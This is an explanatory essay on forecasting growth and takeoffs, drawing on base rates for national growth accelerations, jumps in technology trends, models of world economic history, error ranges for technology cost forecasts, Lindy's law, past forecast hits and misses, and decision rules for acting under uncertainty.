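National economies provide better-documented base rates. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2005) counts an acceleration when a country's income per person grows by at least 3.5% a year for eight years, at least 2 percentage points faster than before. Income must also end up above its earlier peak, which excludes mere recoveries. Across 106 countries, the paper found 83 accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992, out of 2,998 country-years. A given country therefore had about a 2.8% chance of starting one in any year, or about 25% over a decade.

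Just over half of these accelerations lasted. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of them for another ten years. Growth stayed above 2% a year in 37 cases, was slower but still positive in 16, and was negative in the other 16. A country therefore has about a 14% chance of starting a lasting acceleration in a given decade.

The number of accelerations depends on the definition and the data. Requiring five years of fast growth instead of eight gives 125 accelerations, and requiring ten gives 37. World Bank data covered 53 of the 83 episodes and confirmed 40 of those, sometimes with a different starting date. In four cases, the World Bank data showed growth slowing when the original data showed it accelerating.

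Someone watching a country that has grown fast for two years needs to know what share of two-year spurts last for eight years. Hausmann and colleagues did not calculate this share, but it must be higher than 2.8%, because most country-years do not belong to a spurt. Published base rates often count takeoffs per year or per country, while a forecaster needs to know what share of early rises become takeoffs.

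The usual explanations of growth hardly improved on the base rate. Accelerations followed 19% of economic liberalizations and 14% of changes in political regime. Hausmann and colleagues counted a match if an acceleration began between one year before the change and five years after it. At 2.8% a year, about 18% of randomly chosen seven-year periods would contain an acceleration anyway. When they combined several predictors in a statistical model, it gave the accelerations that really happened an average probability of 10.1%, compared with 6.6% for all cases. (Both figures exceed 2.8% because the model counts the three years around each start.)

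### Why fast growth usually fades

A country that grows unusually fast in one decade usually grows at a more ordinary pace in the next. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Growth in any decade depends partly on lasting features of a country and partly on temporary conditions, and the fastest growers tend to be those whose temporary conditions were good. The best forecast from past growth alone is

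future growth = average + b × (past growth − average),

where b measures persistence. Simple extrapolation assumes that b is 1. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, estimated b from the records of up to 142 countries and got between 0.2 and 0.4 from one decade to the next. With b = 0.3 and an average of 2%, a country growing at 8% a year should slow to 3.8%. Past growth explained only 6% to 13% of the differences in growth a decade later.

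Very fast growth faded in nearly the same way. Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. By 2010, 21 of them had ended, 19 in a slowdown and two in even faster growth. In the median case, growth then fell to 2.1%, close to the world average. They expected China to slow down too, mainly "because that is what rapid growth does".

China's later growth supports Pritchett and Summers. The country had averaged 9.7% a year from 2000 to 2010, and their regression predicted 5.0% for 2013 to 2023. Official figures for those years average about 5.6%, much closer to the prediction than to the earlier trend. One country is a small test, but they made the forecast when it was unusual to predict a sharp slowdown.

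### Jumps in technology

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for sudden jumps in technological trends to judge how likely one is in AI. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress arrives. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

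The survey covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve of them (32%) had at least one jump of 100 years or more that clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events caused all of these jumps, among them the first nuclear weapons and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best an upper limit for trends in general.

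Jumps are much rarer if we count by data point or by year. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, clear jumps, and a trend had 0.001 of them per year. The first figure is a rough starting point for judging a surprising new record, and the second for estimating the chance of a jump next year. The two AI trends, chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition error rates from 2010 to 2012, contain no jump of even ten years' progress, though the image recognition data cover only two years.

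A jump also differs from a takeoff, because growth may not stay fast afterward. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that Egyptian builders raised the record height of structures from about 13 meters to 146.5 meters in roughly a century, and that nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and apparently forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are a better example of a takeoff. The highest temperature at which one worked had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year, but after a discovery in 1987 it rose by 5.7 kelvins a year. Since only some jumps start a period of faster growth, takeoffs must be rarer than the survey's counts of jumps suggest.

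### Three readings of world economic history

The world economy is the hardest case because there is only one, and its growth has shifted only a few times. Researchers have interpreted this record in at least three ways.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a series of exponentials, each much faster than the one before. If x and y are the output of an old and a new mode, total output is

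(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

With a = 1 this is a simple sum. A larger a makes the switch between modes more abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson fitted three modes to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC:

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold |
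| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold |

If the next speed-up were as large as the earlier ones, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. This estimate depends strongly on the model. When Hanson instead added up four exponentials, which fitted almost as well, he got a next doubling time of about three weeks to four years. An early announcement in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave one month to four years.

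Hanson prefers the three-mode model, but it has predicted less accurately than the four exponentials. Fitted to data up to 1900, it forecast that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, while the four exponentials forecast 35-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold. From 2000 to 2019, the three-mode model implies a doubling time of about 13 years, but output took 19 years to double.

In the second reading, growth is hyperbolic, and its rate is proportional to yᴮ, where y is output and B is above zero. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that this happens because a larger population has more ideas, everyone can use those ideas, and the better technology supports a still larger population. He estimated B at 1.22 by fitting world population from one million BC to 1960.

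Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a similar equation to world output since 10,000 BC and adds random shocks, so that history could have gone differently. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. In the model's median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. Other choices of data give median dates from 2041 to 2060. Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

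This curve fits recent growth rates poorly, as did von Foerster's curve for population. A hyperbola with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies a growth rate of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, in 2019. Actual growth averaged less than 4% from 2000 to 2019. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, without a clear acceleration.

The third reading is that productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that this describes productivity better than an exponential across countries and periods, and that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, add that professional forecasts also follow the additive pattern. Between these increases the percentage growth rate slowly falls, so on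 this reading a long slowdown is normal and is little help in predicting the next increase.

### Why the early data can't choose between them

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel argues that history gives less reason to expect explosive growth than many people suppose. The hyperbolic model may no longer predict such growth if its key parameter is estimated from more recent data, and it probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. Garfinkel considers it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a single transition rather than part of a smooth acceleration. Garfinkel also fitted the hyperbolic equation to population estimates up to 1700 and got a value of B between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes values close to Roodman's, but also zero, which means exponential growth.

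Whether early population growth appears to speed up can depend on a single uncertain estimate. In the population history that Roodman uses, there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 610 million in 1700. Population multiplied 43-fold before the year 1, but would have multiplied about 1,800-fold at the growth rate that followed, so growth seems to have sped up a great deal. But Roodman works with an uncertainty of 75% either way for the year 1. If the true figure was 75% higher, or about 300 million, population multiplied 74-fold before the year 1, compared with 69-fold at the later growth rate, so growth did not speed up.

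This shows that nobody can tell a smooth hyperbola from a few separate steps using data this poor. It doesn't show that growth was steady, because even on the higher figure, population could have grown slowly for thousands of years, quickly after farming spread, and then slowly again. The rise in growth since 1700 is well documented, but it is consistent with all three readings.

### What two or three cases can support

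A few past shifts are enough to show that large changes in growth are possible, but they are little help in predicting when the next one will come or how large it will be.

Hanson's two speed-ups, 246-fold and 144-fold, correspond to 7.9 and 7.2 halvings of the doubling time. If the size of the next speed-up, measured in halvings, comes from the same normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval based on these two values runs from −0.2 to 15.2 halvings. The next doubling time could then be anything from slightly more than 6.3 years, which is no speed-up, to about an hour and a half. Hanson narrows this range to between 3.5 days and 7 weeks by including a third case, the change from animal brain growth to human population growth, which was 7.3 halvings. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from a case that Hanson admits isn't directly comparable with the others.

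The estimated chance of another shift depends on whether one measures the wait in years or in doublings of world output. Two shifts in two million years give a 0.01% chance of another in the next century. But output has doubled only about 25 times in that time, which gives an 8% chance per doubling. If output keeps doubling every 19 years, the chance for the next century is then 34%. Doublings seem the better measure, because a larger economy has more people and resources with which to discover something new. But with only two events, the 95% interval runs from 5% to 78%. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that neither continued growth at the current pace nor an explosion is certain.

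### Choosing a reference class

The choice between years and doublings is an instance of the reference-class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate, and no rule identifies the right one. Before its boom in the 1960s, South Korea could be classed as a country, an Asian country or a poor country. The chance of an acceleration was 2.8% a year across all countries, 4.9% in Asia and 1.9% in Africa.

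The examples in a narrower class are more similar to the case at hand, but there are fewer of them. Asia's rate is based on 18 accelerations, so its 95% interval runs from about 2.9% to 7.7%, compared with 2.2% to 3.4% for the whole sample. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because they are calculated as if accelerations were independent. Narrowing the class further would soon leave Korea as the only example.

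The choice of reference class also leaves room for bias, since someone who expects a takeoff can usually find a class in which they are common. It helps to choose the class before looking up its rate and to try several plausible classes. Rates of 2% and 5% may lead to the same decision, but if the classes give 0.01% and 34%, the forecaster should report both and explain why one seems more relevant.

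### Series that someone noticed

Base rates are too high when people count only the starts that succeeded. Businesses that failed and posts that nobody shared leave few records, and the push of the past, described earlier, makes the survivors' early growth misleading too. The same bias makes the long growth of rich countries look more reliable than it is, since a country counts as a leading economy partly because its growth lasted. Pritchett and Summers point out that extrapolating Denmark's growth before the First World War predicts its income in 2010 to within about 1%. Argentina's growth did not last, although in 1890 the country was about as rich as France or Germany and much richer than Italy or Norway.

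World history has the most extreme form of this bias. One version of Roodman's model starts a million years ago and gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off. The fact that humanity did take off doesn't refute the model, because only people living after a takeoff could write economic history. Roodman offers this selection effect as one explanation of the result. The other is that the model leaves out too much.

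Another bias arises because people notice a series after an unusually good run. Anyone who applies the 5% test to 100 flat series should expect five false alarms and has a 99% chance of at least one. If a newspaper reports only the most striking of these, its readers see one impressive rise and don't know about the other 99 series. Pritchett and Summers compare this to the observation that public figures often suffer a reversal soon after appearing on the cover of *Time*. The reversals happen because editors choose people at a high point, from which most decline.

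As with trend breaks, the forecaster can test only the data that arrive after the series attracted attention, or can estimate how many series other people were watching and raise the threshold accordingly. With 100 series, a false alarm rate of 0.05% for each keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%.

### When the mechanism should override the base rate

A base rate treats a case as typical of its class, but sometimes we know why a case is different. Grace gives the example of intercontinental missiles, which in 1957 raised the top speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic by about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. The base rate for such jumps is tiny. But a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it must reach about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of aircraft at the time. Rockets were also improving faster than planes. Anyone following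 both trends could have predicted a huge jump in speed as soon as a rocket could cross the Atlantic.

The best argument for relying on a mechanism is that history contains no examples of something truly new. In the thousand years before 1945, explosives became about four times as powerful for the same weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for the same weight. A forecaster could have given that jump a sensible probability from the physics of nuclear fission, but not from the record of earlier explosives.

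Pritchett and Summers give several reasons to distrust such arguments in economics. A country's lasting features, such as geography, are easy to forecast but can't explain growth that comes and goes, while features that change quickly might explain it but are hard to forecast. People also invent convincing explanations after the fact. In the late 1980s, many experts credited Japan's boom to its industrial policy and close ties between companies, but a decade later the conventional view was nearly the opposite. Economic liberalization also had a plausible mechanism, yet growth accelerations followed it hardly more often than a randomly chosen year.

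Forecasters can also go wrong by relying on physics. Scientists thought the standard theory of superconductors ruled out any that worked above about 30 kelvins, until they found one in 1987 that worked above 90. A forecaster who trusted the theory would have been more wrong than one who allowed for occasional jumps.

The missile argument is more convincing than the arguments about Japan because it uses quantities that people could measure beforehand, and because the required speed follows from physics rather than from the series being forecast. A mechanism that meets both conditions can reasonably outweigh a low base rate. A persuasive story without numbers should change the forecast less. If such a story is three times as likely to exist before a takeoff as before an ordinary rise, it raises a 2% chance of takeoff to only about 6%.

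The dispute about world growth also involves a mechanism of this kind, Kremer's feedback loop, which needs higher output to produce more people. That link has broken, since the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s while output rose. This is a better explanation of why growth stopped accelerating than the hyperbolic curve provides. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a future acceleration. If AI systems could do researchers' work, they would restore the loop, because higher output could pay for more of them. This is a good reason to put the chance of faster growth above what the last two centuries alone suggest. But unlike the missile argument, it includes no measured threshold, so it can't be used to predict when growth would accelerate.

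## How far ahead to extrapolate, and with what range

After measuring a growth rate and comparing the case with similar ones, a forecaster must decide how far to extend the trend and how much error to allow for. Error grows the further ahead the forecast goes, because new shocks accumulate and a small mistake in the growth rate matters more every year. There is good evidence of how quickly error grows in forecasts of technology costs.

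### A range that widens with the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift r, which is negative when the cost falls. The yearly shocks are permanent and have a standard deviation of s. To forecast h years ahead, Farmer and Lafond extend the average of the last m yearly changes in the logarithm.

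Future shocks add h·s² to the variance of the forecast's error. The estimate of r has a variance of s²/m, and extending it for h years multiplies its error by h, which adds h²·s²/m. In total,

variance of the error = s²·(h + h²/m).

The two terms are equal when h = m. When the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover, most of the forecast's error therefore comes from the estimated growth rate.

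The next table uses the formula to forecast cost ten years ahead for a technology with r = −0.10 and s = 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's values for solar modules. The central forecast is 37% of today's cost.

| Yearly changes used, m | h + h²/m | Standard deviation, log scale | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0.82 | 4% to 360% of today's cost | 2% to 710% |
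| 20 | 15 | 0.58 | 11% to 124% | 7% to 188% |

With five observed changes, the forecast range includes a tripling of the cost. Four times as much data only halves the variance, because more data doesn't reduce future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and Japanese beer. From each past year, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five changes, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Their explanation is that shocks in neighboring years tend to go in the same direction and so cancel out less. With a single correlation setting for all technologies, the formula matched the errors well, and the table's last column uses that setting. But correlations estimated directly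 from the cost data were much weaker, so the setting probably also makes up for other faults in the model, such as not allowing for changes in trend.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, so old data were still useful. They found some evidence that in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted.

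The test was also somewhat too easy. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop, so even the wider ranges are probably too narrow for a new technology.

A short record also gives a poor estimate of s. Across the 53 technologies, s was roughly 0.02 + 0.76 times the rate at which the cost fell, so faster progress was less steady. This suggests an s of about 0.10 when the cost falls at 0.10 per year, and about 0.40 when it falls at 0.50.

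### How long a trend should last

The formula treats the average growth rate as permanent. If we know nothing about why a trend might end, its age gives a rough idea of how long it will last.

Suppose a trend has lasted T years and we have no reason to think we are seeing it at a special point in its life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least another t years if that share is at most T/(T + t), so

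probability of lasting another t years = T/(T + t).

The physicist J. Richard Gott made this argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), estimating with 95% confidence that our species' total lifetime will be 0.2 to 8 million years. This pattern, in which older things have longer futures, is also called Lindy's law.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies the law to AI progress, as a default for people who don't trust any model of what drives it. If the trend began seven years ago, in 2019, the essay gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years, which matches the formula (1 − 7/9). The essay calls another seven years the average, but that is the median. The average under this rule is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. The 95% range for the remaining time is nine weeks to 273 years, which is too wide to be of much use.

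The answer also depends on which trend we mean. The faster growth in METR's time horizons began around 2024. At three years old, this trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years, although growth might then slow to its earlier rate rather than stop.

Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that the rule can hold even if trends don't become sturdier with age. The effect also arises when a trend's chance of ending stays constant, provided that we are uncertain what that chance is. A trend that has survived for a long time probably has a low chance of ending. If a trend has lasted T years and ends at an unknown constant rate λ, with every value of λ equally likely beforehand, its chance of surviving another t years is T/(T + t).

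This version can include a base rate. If λ instead has an exponential distribution with mean 1/*a*, the chance that the trend lasts another *t* years becomes (*a* + *T*)/(*a* + *T* + *t*), as if the trend were *a* years older. If comparable trends end at an average rate of 10% a year, so that *a* = 10, the seven-year-old trend has an 11% chance of ending within two years, about half the original figure.

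### When the rule fails

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's derivation doesn't support forecasts about a particular thing whose age we know. If we pick things at random times in their lives, half of them will be less than halfway through. Once we learn that one of them is a 14-year-old dog, our forecast should depend on how long dogs live. Gott's rule then holds only if our prior probability for a total lifetime of T is proportional to 1/T², which means we can't identify any typical time scale.

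In 1999 Caves offered Gott a bet on this point. From a list he had compiled of 24 dogs, Caves chose the six that were over ten years old and offered to bet $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its 1999 age.

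Gott, in *Space Longevity*, reports a 94.55% success rate for the 95% range on 313 world leaders in power on the same day in 1993. This is a good result, but Caves's objection applies here too. The range should succeed for about 95% of a group chosen without regard to age, even if the rule gives absurd forecasts for the group's oldest and youngest members.

Forecasters should therefore use a known mechanism or limit instead of the rule, as *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also accepts. For AI progress, they know only some of the limits.

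Mechanisms matter most when there is no trend yet. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, and badly for those it can't do at all. For example, a 2016 table of AI's important abilities didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil prefers to reason from the resources the human brain and its evolution required.

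Such reasoning can leave as much uncertainty as a trend does. Erdil assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's takes at most 10⁴⁵ computing operations, and that AI developers have used up to 10³⁰. If every power of ten in between is equally likely and computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that other factors should raise it again. The same method gives 50% if the upper limit is 10³⁶, so the answer depends heavily on the limit, which nobody has measured.

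### Should we presume that exponentials continue?

Some forecasters presume by default that a rising curve will keep rising, even when its known causes are running out. They argue that skeptics are often right that a particular cause, such as smaller transistors, is nearly exhausted. In this view, skeptics overlook the new cause that takes over, because obstacles are easier to foresee than ways around them.

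Critics reply that we can't infer from this how long the flat stretches between one cause and the next will last. World population growth has slowed for 60 years, and someone who extrapolated Spain's economy in 2009 would have been badly wrong. Physical limits also rule out the presumption in the very long run. A population of 1,000 that grew by 0.9% a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years.

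Much of this dispute is about which trends to count. The presumption that a trend will continue works fairly well for Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, whose costs kept falling at close to their earlier rates. It works badly for countries, which Pritchett and Summers found keep only 20% to 40% of their unusual growth from one decade to the next. A forecaster therefore needs to know how past trends of the same kind turned out, because a single presumption for all exponentials would be too strong for some kinds and too weak for others.

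### Six forecasts and their outcomes

Well-known forecasts have erred in both directions:

| Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Moore, 1965: 65,000 components on a chip in 1975 | Five data points from 1959 to 1965 | About 65,000 on the most complex chips |
| International Energy Agency scenario, about 2014: solar supplies 16% of electricity in 2050 | Analysts' judgment | 6% in 2024, growing by about 30% a year |
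| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), September 2014: 550,000 reported Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January, or 1.4 million including unreported ones | Cases doubling every 15 to 40 days | About 19,000 reported cases |
| Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir, 1990: about 200,000 US AIDS cases in total, with few new ones by the mid-1990s | A falling growth rate up to 1987 | Over 500,000 cases by the end of 1995 |
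| OpenAI, 2018: computing used in the largest AI training runs doubles every 3.4 months | Models from 2012 to 2017 | Doubling about every six months |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026: AI time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Growth since 2019, adjusted upward | About 40 hours in November |

Moore, who later co-founded Intel, saw that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component had doubled every year, and he extrapolated ten more doublings, to 1975. He also checked that heat and manufacturing defects would not stop the growth. Even so, he was lucky that his forecast came so close. With six yearly changes and the scatter that Farmer and Lafond found in transistor costs, the 95% range for 1975 would have run from 1/24 of his forecast to 24 times it. In 1975 Moore slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years. Yearly doubling would have given a forecast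 of 67 million components for 1985, when the largest memory chips had a few million at most.

The solar scenario was the agency's optimistic one, yet at the current pace solar will supply 16% of electricity before 2030. The official yearly forecasts mentioned earlier were also too low. But simple extrapolation did badly too. Farmer and Lafond noted that the past trend would take solar to 20% of the world's energy by 2027. It supplied about 2% in 2024 and is on course for roughly 5%, because its growth slowed.

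The CDC's figure was a projection of what would happen if nobody did more to stop Ebola. The same report estimated that the epidemic would nearly end by January if 70% of patients received care in conditions that limited transmission. People did change their behavior, and governments and aid groups built treatment centers. The projection also assumed exponential growth for almost five months, but district data later showed that most local outbreaks were growing more slowly than that. We can't tell from the totals how much of the error came from each cause.

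Bregman and Langmuir used Farr's law, a 19th-century rule based on smallpox deaths. It assumes that each period's growth factor is a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.8 and the first factor is 2, the next factors are 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82, so 100 cases become 200, 320, 410, 419 and then 344. Cases therefore follow a bell curve. Growth in AIDS cases was slowing, but slowing growth doesn't imply a peak. US cases had risen roughly as a power of time, and if a series grows as the square of time, its growth factors keep falling but never drop below 1. The US total reached about 250,000 by the end of 1992, before a broader definition of AIDS added more cases.

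OpenAI's analysts, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, didn't make a firm forecast, but they thought it unwise to assume that the trend would soon stop. It slowed almost at once. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about twice as much computing as training AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas the trend implied 550 times as much. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that training computing had doubled about every six months since 2010. Calculating the costs would have given some warning. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year, so if computers improve by 40% a year, spending must grow about eightfold a year. If a run cost $1 million, a run that kept up with the trend five years later would cost $37 billion.

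Cotra started from a time horizon of about five hours. Doubling a little less than twice a year would have brought it to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra forecast 24 because growth might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The next month, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* called the forecast "much too conservative" and guessed over 100 hours. If the original forecast's distribution was normal on a log scale, it gave a horizon of over 100 hours about a 1% chance.

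So far the original forecast looks better than the revision. On METR's longer tasks, the best models reached about 40 hours in November, which is at the edge of the original range and less than half the revised guess. The comparison is imprecise because the tasks have changed and the year isn't over. But the Opus 4.6 estimate behind the revision was very uncertain and should have moved the forecast less.

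### What separated the hits from the misses

Which forecasts did well seems to depend on whether the cause of growth could last until the forecast date. Moore had looked for technical obstacles and found none, whereas OpenAI's trend needed budgets that few companies could have afforded. Ebola spread through behavior that people had strong reasons to change. The number of doublings doesn't explain the difference, because Moore's forecast covered ten, about as many as OpenAI's trend implied between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

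The forecasts that were too low assumed a slowdown or a peak without measuring what would cause it. For solar power, this was a smaller mistake in the first few years than in the long run, because growth did slow. Cotra's forecast included a range, so readers could see that 40 hours was a moderate surprise.

These six forecasts are famous, and forecasters often become famous for being very right or very wrong. They show what can go wrong, but Farmer and Lafond's thousands of routine forecasts are much better evidence of how often it does.

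### Combining several curves in one forecast

Far enough ahead, the choice of curve matters more than the noise in the data, and a range based on one curve leaves out that uncertainty. Fitting an S-curve to early data doesn't solve this, because the estimated ceiling can be far off. In simulations in *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), when only the first 5% of the curve was visible, the estimated growth rate was about right, but the median estimate of the ceiling was only 40% of the true value. Another common method had a median estimate of 70% of the true value, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times as high.

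Information about other technologies helps in forecasting a new one. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, found that 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, followed S-curves of nearly the same shape. Forecasts using that shape were typically within a factor of two of the actual value, even when made decades ahead with a technology at only 5% of its ceiling. All 120 technologies had succeeded, however, so the result may not apply to one that could still fail. The paper's 90% range for solar power in 2050 is still wide, at 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, compared with 13 to 470 in Wagenvoort's thesis.

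A forecaster can make a simpler version by choosing a few curves, giving each a weight, and adding a range around each that widens with the horizon. Solar supplied 1.9 PWh in 2024 and was growing by about 30% a year. Wagenvoort estimates that this output was between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual ceiling, with a median of 2.2%. The ceiling would be 14 PWh if the 14% estimate is right and 86 PWh if the median is right. The weights below are only illustrative.

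| Curve | Weight | 2030, PWh | 2040, PWh | Yearly growth, 2030–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 14 PWh | 25% | 6.9 | 13 | 11% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 86 PWh | 50% | 8.7 | 54 | 24% |
| Exponential | 25% | 9.2 | 126 | 30% |
| Combined median and 90% range | | 8 (5–14) | 52 (8–200) | |

The combined range uses Farmer and Lafond's simpler formula, with s = 0.1, m = 20 and normally distributed errors. It is the range that would result from repeatedly picking a curve at random according to the weights and adding a random error. For 2030 the curves nearly agree, so most of the range comes from noise. By 2040 the highest curve is almost ten times the lowest, and most of the range comes from not knowing which curve is right. Averaging the curves would give 62 PWh and hide this disagreement.

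The weights should reflect both how well each type of curve has predicted similar series and any limits known from outside the data. Solar has grown roughly exponentially for about three decades, so the survival rule gives that growth a 65% chance of lasting until 2040. But if it did, solar output would then exceed all the useful energy the world consumes today, about 80 PWh. That is a good reason to give the exponential a much lower weight for 2040, though not for 2030.

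The forecaster should also write down which observation would change the weights, and by how much. Growth up to 2030 won't change them much. Even if it exactly matches the lowest curve, the odds of that curve against the exponential only double. Growth from 2030 to 2035 is far more informative. An average of 11% a year would multiply the odds of the lowest curve by about 30 against the middle one and 700 against the exponential, or by about 7 and 45 if shocks are as correlated as Farmer and Lafond's errors suggest. Growth above 17% a year would favor the middle curve over the lowest one.

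## Deciding before the evidence is conclusive

Even a good forecast usually leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. How much evidence to require before acting depends on how much would be lost by responding to growth that would have stopped by itself, and by waiting while real growth continues.

### When the odds justify acting

Suppose acting costs C and, if the growth is real, prevents a loss of L. Let p be the probability that it is real. Holding back has an expected cost of p·L, while acting costs C either way, so acting is cheaper when

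p·L > C, or p > C/L.

L is only the avoidable part of the loss. A vaccine that arrives after an epidemic's peak prevents little, however deadly the disease.

In the earlier example, where one alarm raised the chance of a takeoff from 2% to 25%, the alarm justifies any response that costs less than a quarter of the loss it would prevent. The same rule shows how much evidence a given response needs. If the response costs C and would prevent a loss of L, the odds of a takeoff must exceed C/(L − C). The odds start at 1:49, so the evidence must multiply them by more than 49C/(L − C).

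| Cost of acting, as a share of the avoidable loss | Probability needed | How many times likelier the data must be in a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 49 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.4 |
| 2% | 2% | 1 (no evidence needed) |

The alarm in that example was 16 times as likely in a takeoff as without one, which is enough to justify acting in the second row but not the first. A conventional 5% significance test ignores how much harm a false alarm or a missed takeoff would do. The rule also applies to each measure separately, so preparations that take little money or effort can be worthwhile long before drastic action is.

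### The price of another round of data

Waiting makes sense only if new data could change the decision, and growth raises its price. Suppose a campaign against a new disease costs $10 million, and there is a 25% chance that the disease will spread and do $400 million of damage if nobody acts. Even an immediate campaign leaves some damage, D, which doubles with each round of data that officials wait for. If the next round settled the question for certain, the expected costs would be

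acting now: C + p·D
waiting: p·(C + 2D).

Waiting is better when the expected extra damage, p·D, is smaller than the expected saving from avoiding a needless campaign, (1 − p)·C. The table's last column assumes an imperfect test, which catches 80% of real outbreaks and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no outbreak. It also assumes that officials take one more round to recognize the outbreaks the test misses.

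| Damage if officials act now, D | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting, perfect data | Cost of waiting, imperfect data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.3 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 14.9 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 26.9 |
| 80 | 30.0 | 42.5 | 50.9 |

All amounts except D are expected costs in millions of dollars. With imperfect data, waiting saves over $5 million when D is 5 but loses almost $7 million three doublings later, even though the probability and the quality of the test are the same. Waiting costs least at the very beginning, which helps because the data are worst then.

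The expected extra damage from waiting also depends on how long a round takes. If officials wait a week while damage doubles every three days, the damage grows fivefold, and the expected extra damage is 4·p·D instead of p·D.

### Weighing evidence as it arrives

An analyst who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every new count will eventually get a false alarm, even if nothing is growing. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War with the sequential probability ratio test, which works as follows:

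1. State two hypotheses, such as "the clinic's weekly fever count averages 100" and "it averages 110".
2. Choose the acceptable chance of a false alarm, α, and of a miss, β.
3. After each observation, divide its probability under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first, take the logarithm, and add it to a running total.
4. Accept the second hypothesis if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), accept the first if it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise take another observation.

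With α = 5% and β = 20%, the upper limit is ln 16, or 2.77, and the lower limit is −1.56. Any series of counts that ends at the upper limit is at least 16 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. If the first hypothesis is true, the chance of ending there is therefore at most 1/16, or 6.25%, however often the analyst checks the data. Wald's test needs about half as many observations on average as a fixed-length test with the same error rates.

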